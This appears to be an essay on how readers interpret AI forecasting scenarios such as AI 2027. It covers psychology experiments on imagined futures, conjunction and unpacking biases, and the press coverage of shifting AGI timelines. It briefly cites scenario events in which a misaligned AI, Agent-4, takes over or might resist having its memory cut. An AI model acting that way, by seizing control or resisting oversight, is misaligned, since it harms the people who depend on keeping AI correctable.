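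A run of the AI Futures Model produces curves and dates. It can show that takeoff lasts 14 months, but it contains no whistleblower, treaty or election, so readers have no human behavior to check for plausibility. Many problems that writers find by working through a story, such as a pause that relies on technology nobody has built, would never appear in the model's output.

Software can add detail to scenarios. On the interactive website *Singularity Possibilities Map*, people answer about 20 questions and see which of 28 outcomes their answers imply. The site then generates short scenes showing how events would affect someone in their profession. Four of the outcomes are versions of a plateau in AI progress, but as with other sets of scenarios, readers can't judge how likely a plateau is from the number of outcomes that include one.

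Language models can also write a story for every run of a simulation, or produce a thousand scenarios from a single request. Those thousand scenarios would look like an ensemble, but how often each outcome appeared would be very hard to interpret, because it would depend on the wording of the request and on the model's training text, which may well include AI 2027 and its imitators. If 600 of the stories ended in a race with China, that might mostly reflect how often people have written about such a race.

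A safer method is to take the frequencies from the simulation and use the language model, or a human writer, only for the details. A team could divide its runs into slow, medium and fast takeoffs, pick a typical run from each group, and write a story using its dates. If 25% of the runs were in the fast group, the team could print that figure above the fast story. As with any scenario, the figure would apply to the whole group, not to the treaty, war or election that the writer added.

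## Experiments on readers of one story and of several

Readers may not use a probability printed above a story, and they form their own impression of how likely the story is. Psychologists have studied such impressions since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, some people imagine, explain or read about a possible future while others don't, and then everyone estimates how likely it is. Most participants were students, and most of the futures were ordinary events such as elections, football games and phone sales. These experiments show how people respond to stories in general, so applying them to stories about AI takes some inference.

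### Imagining one future

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he had a better chance than the others did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups made similar predictions of the team's record.

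Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined result came about, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it. This matters for published scenarios because most readers follow an explanation someone else has written.

Imagining something can also affect what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it more likely that this would happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. They may have wanted cable more after picturing it, so the subscriptions are weaker evidence than the first result that imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

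Knowing that a story is invented doesn't prevent the effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) summarises a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained a possible later event, such as the patient's suicide. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely afterwards. In another experiment, people were still more confident a week later in a theory they had explained. A label such as "a recommendation, not a prediction" may therefore protect readers less than its writers hope.

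*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments like these and suggested an explanation for their results. To imagine or explain a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing this, they interpret the evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it. They become more confident in the possibility at the expense of alternatives that may be just as good.

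If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should be enough to raise their confidence in it. A long scenario makes readers do this for many pages. Someone reading about the committee's vote in AI 2027 has to accept, at least for the moment, that China stole Agent-2 in February and that Agent-4 is misaligned.

Imagining a future can also make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an unfamiliar disease. Doing so made catching it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when they were vague and hard to picture. People seem to treat the difficulty of imagining an event as evidence against it.

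### Detailed forecasts that seem likelier than their parts

A story can't be more probable than any single event in it, but people often judge it to be. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. Tversky and Kahneman asked about other events in the same way, and asked 245 students the question about a flood. The figures are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

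| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The numbers in the last column should never be higher than those in the column before it, because any suspension that follows an invasion also counts as a suspension. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The people who read about an invasion were given a reason for the suspension, while the others had to think of one themselves.

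The added cause made the least difference in the flood question and the second least in the oil question. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning prices adds little. In related problems, they found that an added motive raised estimates when it was plausible but didn't come to mind immediately. A scenario that shows an unfamiliar route to a familiar disaster might therefore raise readers' estimates more than one that repeats a well-known route.

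They also warned that judging probability from scenarios favours outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps. A plan can succeed in one orderly way that is easy to write down, but it can also fail through many different mishaps, each too unlikely to get its own story. Someone who reads a detailed account of a treaty working, such as Plan A in AI 2040, may underestimate the combined probability of those mishaps.

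Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Readers of a scenario could likewise imagine 100 futures, count those in which AI causes a catastrophe, and then count how many of these follow the story they have just read.

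### When a second story helps

Hirt and Markman ran three experiments to test whether explaining a second outcome undoes the effect of explaining the first. In the first experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. The information showed no relationship between taking risks and doing well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others explained why they might make worse ones. On a scale from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (much better), the first group averaged 10.1 and the second 5.9. Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2.

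Students who explained two possible relationships gave averages between 8.2 and 8.9, about the same as those who explained nothing. The second explanation didn't have to be the opposite of the first. A student who had explained why risk-takers do better could cancel the effect by explaining why risk-taking might make no difference. Students who explained two possibilities did not become less confident in their answers.

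In the second experiment, the researchers gave 548 students detailed information about two high school football teams before a match. Explaining a convincing win by one team made students favour that team, but most of this effect disappeared among students who explained both a convincing win and a narrow win by the same team. The facts these students remembered still favoured that team more often than the facts remembered by students who explained nothing, so the second explanation had not worked by balancing their memories. Hirt and Markman concluded that finding a second explanation makes people realise how hard the outcome is to predict and then start to consider other possibilities.

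They tested this in the third experiment with 115 baseball fans, who estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993. Most of them first explained an Expos win, and some also explained a win by another team:

| What the fans explained | Chance they gave the Expos | Average rank they gave the Phillies (1 = first place) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 2.6 |
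| Expos win | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos win, then Cardinals win | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos win, then Cubs win | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos win, then Marlins win | 64% | 3.3 |

Explaining a Cardinals or Cubs win as well removed all or most of the effect. Fans in those two groups also predicted a higher finish for the Philadelphia Phillies, although none of them had to write about that team. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Fans who explained only an Expos win seem to have overlooked the Phillies, while explaining a believable second story reminded the others of a third possibility.

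Trying to explain a win by the Florida Marlins made almost no difference. The Marlins were a new team, and new teams usually do very badly in their first season. Fans who tried to explain a Marlins win still gave the Expos a 64% chance of winning and were nearly as confident in their predictions about the Expos as fans who had explained only an Expos win. In the groups that explained a win by a second team, people who thought that team less likely to win also tended to give the Expos a higher chance.

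A second story can bring people back to what they would have believed without any story, but that belief may itself be inaccurate. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance while ranking the Phillies at least as highly. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams. Asking about one team by name may have inflated the fans' estimate of its chances even without any explanation.

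### Good endings that readers find unlikely

The Marlins result matters for AI 2027 because some readers find its slowdown ending implausible. Max Harms of MIRI, for example, thought it relied on miracles. Nobody has shown that readers treat an implausible ending as fans treated the Marlins, but if they do, Harms and readers like him would think the race ending almost as likely as if they had read it alone. They might even take the implausible slowdown ending as a sign that no good outcome is realistic.

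The effect of a second ending would then depend on the reader. Someone at an AI company who expects alignment to be manageable may find the slowdown ending believable and the race ending far-fetched, so the race ending could make no difference to them. Two readers of a scenario with two endings might therefore disagree more than they would if each found both endings plausible.

Good endings also tend to be harder to picture. Most people can imagine a pandemic or a war, but few can say what an ordinary day would be like after superintelligence has ended poverty. If the disease experiment is a guide, readers given a vague good ending could think a good future less likely than they would if given no good ending at all. More detail would help, although readers might then overestimate how likely the particular version described is.

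The firefighter experiment suggests that a second story only has to seem possible to readers and need not be the opposite of the first. Writers who can't think of a credible happy ending could instead describe AI progress slowing for ten years, or several companies sharing power uncomfortably. Either might weaken readers' belief in the race ending more than a triumph they find implausible.

### Whether scenario sets make people less sure

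Scenario planners have long claimed that sets of scenarios make people less overconfident. Schoemaker tested this in 1993 with MBA students. The students picked a strategic issue and chose quantities that mattered to it, such as a profit margin or a market share. They gave a best guess and a range for each quantity, and their ranges were wider after they used scenarios.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found what looks like the opposite. In their study, 186 people read zero, one or two scenarios and then forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago or the world's population, over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

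In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues suggest two reasons why Schoemaker's results differed from Kuhn and Sniezek's. First, Kuhn and Sniezek compared their readers with people who saw no scenarios, but Schoemaker had no such group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering a second time. Second, his students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting. When Phadnis and colleagues tested the effect of several scenarios on transport experts, the experts changed most of their judgements, but their average confidence stayed almost the same, at about 81%.

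The two older studies also measured different things. In this research, uncertainty refers to the range of values someone considers possible, and confidence refers to how sure they are that a particular forecast is right. The two can rise together. After reading two scenarios, a student might widen a forecast of next year's market share from 18–22% to 12–28% and also feel surer of a best guess of 20%, having thought about it more. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty, even though a second scenario didn't lower their confidence. Asking readers how sure they feel, for example in a questionnaire after a workshop, is therefore a risky way to judge a set of scenarios.

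### A best case beside a worst case

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (2019), Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal asked 68 business students in Turkey to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets. All the students saw graphs of demand over the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs, a second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read stronger versions of both.

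The demand figures varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The group without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, the group with mild scenarios by 24, and the group with strong scenarios by 23. Commercial forecasting software missed by 11. The students who read scenarios also made worse decisions about how many units to produce.

The students seem to have given most weight to whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph. If sales had just gone up, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and the students discounted the pessimistic one. People tend to read too much into the most recent figure even without scenarios. For products with less variable demand, each extra unit in the last week raised forecasts by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 units with them. The students evidently didn't weigh the two scenarios equally,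 even though both were on the same page and of similar length.

The scenarios didn't make students allow for more variation either. The researchers asked how likely demand was to fall within 5% of each forecast, and used the answers to estimate how much variation each student expected. The true standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was 12.5 units for half of the products and 25 for the rest. The estimates from students' answers were about 5 or 6 units for both kinds of product, with or without scenarios. Only six of the 408 estimates were too high. Yet students who had read scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting at 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 on average.

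This experiment was bound to make scenarios look bad for accuracy, because next week's demand had nothing to do with a good review or a dispute with a supplier, and a student who took either scenario seriously would do worse. Real scenarios, however, can contain useful information. The experiment is better evidence about how people divide their attention between two stories, and it suggests that recent news could determine which AI scenario readers believe. A reader given a set of scenarios might remember the plateau after a month of disappointing models and the fast takeoff after a major breakthrough.

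Goodwin and colleagues also review earlier work with similar findings. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and "middle ground" scenarios, and the readers became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Önkal and others found in 2013 that scenarios made people more confident when they gave their forecasts as ranges. Other experiments suggest that people may prefer optimistic scenarios and ignore pessimistic ones.

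Two opposite stories can also make each other seem more extreme. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, a related experiment from 2019, people forecast what would happen if a particular scenario came true. Some had also seen a scenario describing the opposite future. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the first scenario and were more confident in them, even though they were asked only about that one. Readers of AI 2027 might similarly imagine the slowdown ending as safer than intended because they compare it with extinction.

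People may do better when they write the scenarios themselves. Goodwin and colleagues cite findings that this makes scenarios more plausible to their users and reduces overconfidence. Koehler found in 1994 that people who came up with their own possible answers before making a prediction considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who judged someone else's answer. This is a reason to prefer tabletop exercises and workshops, where people help create the story, to published sets that they only read.

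### The unpacking effect

In the experiments on second explanations, people answered one question about the final outcome. When people instead estimate the probabilities of several outcomes one at a time, they judge an outcome more likely once someone has described its specific versions. Psychologists call this bias the unpacking effect.

Tversky and Koehler explained it in 1994 with support theory. People don't assign probabilities to events themselves, according to the theory, but to descriptions of events. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, called its support and written s. The judged chance that A is true rather than B depends on how their support compares:

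P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that a general description has no more support than its specific versions have in total. If A can happen as A₁ or A₂, and not as both, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Specific descriptions of an event remind people of ways it could happen that they had forgotten, and make the other ways easier to picture. Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate what share of deaths in the United States had various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category put their share at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

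Here is an invented example about AI. A reader judges the chance of a catastrophe in three different ways:

| How the question divides the future | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 30 | 70 | 30/100 = 30% |
| AI takeover (20), war over AI (15) or engineered pandemic (15), or no catastrophe | 50 | 70 | 50/120 = 42% |
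| The same three catastrophes, or a plateau (35), a treaty (35) or successful alignment (40) | 50 | 110 | 50/160 = 31% |

The rows differ only in how the possible outcomes are described. Describing three kinds of disaster raises the estimated chance of disaster from 30% to 42%, and describing three ways to avoid one brings it almost back to 30%. A set with several stories about disaster and only one about success could therefore make disaster seem more likely, even if each story is reasonable. The British government's 2023 set, for example, contained no largely favourable future. The story its officials added in 2026 may have reduced this effect as well as giving policymakers something to aim for.

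A reader can also judge each story against everything else, which causes a different error. Suppose four stories cover every possibility, and each has a support of 20 once a reader has read it. While judging one, the reader thinks of the other three only vaguely, as "something else happens", which has a support of 40 instead of 60. The reader then gives each story a probability of 20/(20 + 40), or 33%, so the four probabilities add up to 133%.

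Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts for two decades. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts worked through scenarios about the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterward, the experts gave the outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, although only one outcome could happen. The more flexible thinkers, whose ordinary forecasts tended to be better, were especially prone to this error. They could see how each story might come true, so they raised its probability.

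Scaling the answers down until they add up to 100% repairs the arithmetic, but still leaves nothing for an outcome that nobody described.

Readers who give the described futures too much probability are less likely to notice the error when there are only two endings. Support theory predicts that the probabilities a person gives two competing outcomes will add up to 100%. A reader who gives the race ending of AI 2027 a 60% chance and the slowdown ending 40% has a total that looks right, but has left nothing for futures in which neither happens. With four or five stories, the probabilities add up to more than 100%, which makes the error easier to see.

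The unpacking effect seems to conflict with the football experiment, in which explaining a second version of a team's win made people favour that team less, but the tasks were different. The football students chose a point on a single scale between the two teams, and the second explanation reminded them that the match was hard to predict. In unpacking experiments, people give each version its own probability, and these are then added up. A scenario set could have either effect, depending on how readers use it. If they ask how sure they are that there will be a disaster, a second story may make them less sure. If they give each story its own percentage, the total will probably be too high.

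### Many tracks on one map

Research on hurricane maps suggests that an ensemble doesn't avoid these problems, even though no single path stands out. Some forecasters draw a set of lines, each showing a track the storm might follow. The lines are a small sample of the possible tracks, so whether one passes over a particular town is partly chance.

Lace Padilla and colleagues showed people maps like this and asked how much damage a hurricane would do to an oil rig at a marked point. People expected more damage when a line passed through the rig than when the nearest line passed slightly to one side. They treated one track among many as a forecast for that location. In later experiments with 303 people, the researchers found that the map's design and what people knew about it both influenced this error.

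A chart of AI forecasts could mislead people in the same way. If one of 30 lines reaches superintelligence in the month of an election, a politician may worry especially about that month, although a different sample from the model would have put the line somewhere else. A set of scenarios can have a similar effect when one story features the reader's own country or profession. A Taiwanese reader of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings may remember the two in which China invades or blockades Taiwan, and give them more weight than a reader in Brazil would.

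Forecasters can reduce this risk by showing how densely the tracks cover each area, for example with shading, although viewers then lose the sense of a storm following one path. They could also show viewers several random samples in turn. If a line crosses the oil rig in one sample but none does in the next, viewers can easily see that the first line was not a forecast for the rig.

### Experiments with stories about AI

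Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). About 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

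This fits the idea that each new story adds to the total without weakening the others. It doesn't test the unpacking effect, though, because people can reasonably worry more about two risks at once, whereas the probabilities of competing outcomes must add up to 100%. Headlines are also far shorter than a scenario with a plot.

No one seems to have tested branching endings directly, but the experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign readers to AI 2027 with the race ending only, the slowdown ending only, both endings in either order, or an unrelated text. Readers would divide 100% between human control, AI takeover and any other outcome, and say when they expected superintelligence. If the second ending worked like a Cardinals win in the baseball experiment, readers of both endings would answer much like people who had read neither. If it worked like a Marlins win,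 they would answer like readers of the race ending alone. A follow-up a month later would show which ending they remembered. Researchers should also ask how plausible each ending seemed, because the baseball experiment suggests that this would explain much of the difference between readers.

### Wider ranges and inflated stories

A scenario set can widen people's ranges and inflate the outcomes it describes at the same time. Suppose a reader is fairly sure that an AI milestone will arrive between 2029 and 2032. The reader then finishes a set with one story in which it arrives in 2028 and another in which it arrives in 2036. These invented figures show what might happen:

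| When the milestone arrives | Before reading | After reading, dividing up 100% | After reading, judging each period alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| 2029–2032 | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Later or never | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **125%** |

In both of the last two columns, the reader gives more probability to the periods the stories describe. The reader who divides up 100% has to take that probability from the middle period, which widens the spread. When the reader judges each period separately, the other estimates don't fall enough to compensate, and the total rises to 125%. Neither reader has given more thought to the milestone coming after 2040 or never, because no story in the set described that.

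Schoemaker suggested something similar in his 1993 paper. He thought scenarios worked because people's tendency to overrate detailed stories can offset their habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. The method is clever, but it doesn't adjust to how overconfident each reader is. Someone who was much too sure before reading will probably improve, while someone whose range was already about right may end up too uncertain or give too much weight to the stories. The Turkish students' ranges did not even widen, so a set of scenarios can also do harm without making readers less overconfident.

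Whether inflated stories are a problem also depends on what people use them for. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Those given scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. This helps a manager who mainly wants to avoid the collapse of a fishery, but a forecaster who paid the same extra attention to the worst futures might overstate the chance of a collapse.

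## How the public read AI 2027 and later scenarios

Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative group of AI 2027's readers or run an experiment with its text. The evidence of what the public took away is limited to headlines, audience figures, the authors' impressions and experiments with other texts. None of these shows how many people remember that the story has two endings.

The closest experiment is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the answers that 815 people in the United States gave to questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. The views of the 97 people whose packet warned of catastrophic risks changed substantially. The other packets explained AI neutrally, and whether they described it in human terms made little or no difference. People can evidently change their minds about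 AI in one sitting, but the researchers asked their questions straight after the reading, so the change may not have lasted. A packet of warnings is also quite different from a story with a good ending and a bad one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts published two months before AI 2027, randomly assigned each expert one of four texts. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid near-future scenario, and another was a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Researchers could test AI 2027 the same way.

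Many people know AI 2027 without having read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. In 2025, 80,000 Hours launched the YouTube channel AI in Context, whose first video was about the scenario. 80,000 Hours says the video has passed 10 million views. By December 2025, the average view had lasted about ten minutes, or 29% of the video, so a large share of viewers must have left long before the end. The makers had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what anyone did. Few viewers are likely to have opened the scenario's footnotes, where the authors explained much of their uncertainty.

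### The year in the title

In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland said that AI 2027 got far more attention than he had expected, a level he would have given roughly a 10% chance. Partly because of the title, many people focused on when AGI would arrive, more so than the team had anticipated. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn it was not the authors' median. He had also hoped for more strong alternative scenarios.

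Lifland can judge the alternative scenarios well, because people sent them to his team. He is less reliable on ordinary readers, because he mostly hears from people who cared enough to write or argue. His account shows that some readers focused on the year, but he gave no figures for how many.

The team had voted on the title. One author had three favourites, "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but in hindsight thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Even that option came with a web address containing the year. Some people who worry about AI risk thought the title gave up credibility for attention. Others replied that a later year would have helped little, because readers would not have forgiven "AI 2029" either if AI still looked like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027.

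The AI 2027 team qualified the date from the start. Scott Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On the scenario's front page, the team described it as "one of many possible futures", but also as their best guess. A reader could easily take that description and the title together to mean that the team expected AGI in 2027.

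On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page of AI 2027. They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. They said they added the note to prevent misunderstandings, and they named no particular article or critic. Earlier that month, Kokotajlo had said publicly that events were moving somewhat slower than in the story and that he now expected AGI around 2030. People who mistook 2027 for his earlier median would have thought he had pushed it back three years.

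### How the delay grew in the news

That misunderstanding reached national newspapers within weeks, after the team released a new forecasting model. In January 2026, AI Futures Project listed four articles with substantial errors, from the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, and found some of the same mistakes in the *Washington Post*. Several outlets had compared the old most likely year with a new estimate of a different kind. The size of the delay depends heavily on which two numbers someone compares:

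| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year for AGI, old and new | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, old and new | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2–3 years |
| Old most likely year and Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3–4 years |
| Old most likely year and the 2034 date for superintelligence in some reports | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

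Only the first two rows compare like with like. The authors' forecasts had moved later, so journalists were right to report a change. But the change was much smaller than some readers would have thought.

Several outlets also presented Lifland's results as the view of Kokotajlo, his better-known colleague, although the new model's website labelled them as based on Lifland's inputs. The team responded by making Kokotajlo's results the default. It also admitted that comparing the dates was tricky, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

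The distributions behind these dates were very wide. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195 or never. Lifland's equivalent range was 2028 to 2165. The *Daily Mirror* nevertheless ran the headline "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". Even after the supposed retreat, Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Readers would have come away with a very different impression if articles had reported the same forecast as a one-in-five chance of AGI within two years rather than as a delay.

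Some newspapers included the qualification further down. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* has almost the same headline as the *Guardian*'s article. Its text reports that the team had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some members had longer timelines. Someone who saw only the headline would have concluded that an expert had been wrong about the date but still expected AI to destroy humanity.

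### Back towards 2027

Less than three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts much of the way back. Kokotajlo announced the change on 2 April 2026 under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Lifland's median for automated coding moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and both men's medians for AGI shifted earlier by about a year and a half, Kokotajlo's to around mid-2029. By spring he had reversed more than half of the real delay in his median since AI 2027 came out. The summer update changed little.

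The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's team calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs had implied a probability of under 4% that the effect would be this large by November.

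The authors now all thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best team of human researchers working without AI. They were less sure about AI that could do all white-collar work, and their estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Most of their methods gave a date of 2027, but one extrapolation gave mid-2028.

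The team's own headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out both the probability and the condition about a slowdown. "After all" also suggests that the team had returned to an old prediction, though it had never thought 2027 more likely than not. The team had objected when journalists made similar simplifications in January.

Some coverage was more careful. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, includes the condition about a slowdown and explains that METR's 80% is a highly uncertain guess. It also gives Kokotajlo's earlier forecast as he had stated it, a 50% chance by a certain date. The headline, which translates as a former OpenAI researcher changing his tune and a super AI researcher possibly coming next year, still presents a revised probability as one man's reversal.

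*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the American defence publication *Defense One*, reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" suits a forecast this uncertain. But superintelligence is more advanced than either milestone the AI Futures Project emphasised, and a reader who went from this headline to the November update could easily confuse them.

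Other forecasters were also changing their minds, but they did not converge on one date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to METR's investigation. In it, the researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also included a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

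### The ending that reached the headlines

A headline can convey one of AI 2027's endings, both or neither. The next table shows six prominent examples rather than a random selection: a *New York Times* interview from the month after publication, the 80,000 Hours video, and four articles included because the AI Futures Project criticised them in January 2026.

| Source | Headline or title | What it leads with | Mentions a good ending? |
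|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" | AI takeover | No |
| 80,000 Hours video | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | Unspecified danger | No |
| *Guardian* | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | Extinction | No |
| *Independent* | "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'" | Extinction | No |
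| *Inc* | "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline" | Extinction | No |
| *Daily Mirror* | "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity" | Extinction | No |

All five news headlines lead with the race ending, and none indicates that the scenario has another. The headlines are good evidence of what people saw if they only glanced at the news, but weaker evidence of what people saw if they read or watched further, because an article can describe both endings under a one-sided headline. In the *New York Times* interview *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) opens by asking whether people will merge with a machine god or be destroyed by their own creation. Neither future is the slowdown ending, in which people stay in control.

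*Inc*'s headline combines the year in the title with the race ending, as a reader who knows only the title and the worst outcome naturally would. In that ending, almost everyone dies in 2030. *AI 2027* never forecasts that humanity will end in 2027.

Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans if it took over at less than 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote AI 2027. Someone who gives a takeover a 60% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if it happens, puts the overall chance of extinction at 30%. That person would expect AI to take over but humanity to survive, a combination the headlines leave out.

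People who read the scenario closely often argued about something other than its endings. In their round-up from spring 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues answered six critics at length, and five of them mainly questioned how fast AI would develop or what would happen before the committee's vote. Only Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked about an event in one of the endings, wondering why Agent-4 would let people cut off its shared memory without fighting back. Kokotajlo replied that this might be an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. The round-up's summary of Max Harms's essay lists eight disagreements but omits his complaint that only the race ending was realistic.

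Politicians' remarks are harder to find. Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee faces a similar dilemma at the branch point, so Vance's answer suggests that at least one important reader thought about the decision as well as the date. But Douthat had brought up the pause, and one answer is little evidence of what other politicians remember.

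### A scenario blamed for a fall in the stock market

Labelling a story clearly doesn't determine how people will use it. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI works so well that companies replace their office staff, who then stop spending. Unemployment passes 10%, and American shares fall 38% from their peak. Citrini labelled the piece at the top as a scenario, not a prediction.

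The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 1% the next day. Shares in companies the memo named, such as American Express and DoorDash, fell much further, and many news reports blamed the memo. But investors had other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and over the weekend the president had raised a replacement global tariff to 15%. IBM's shares fell about 13% on the Monday, after Anthropic promoted its coding tool as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language important to IBM's business. Software shares had also been falling for weeks over fears about AI.

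The losses of the companies named in the memo are better evidence that it mattered than the fall in the whole market, since tariffs don't obviously explain why investors would single out a food-delivery company. It is impossible to tell from one day how much of the market's fall the memo caused.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors need not have ignored the label. If they had raised their estimate of the chance of such a crisis from 1% to 3%, and the crisis would cut share prices by 38%, that change would justify a fall of about 0.8%. Someone can take a scenario seriously enough to sell some shares while still being 97% sure it won't happen. Headlines about a story that "crashed" the market don't show how small a change in belief might have been enough.

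### AI 2040 in the news

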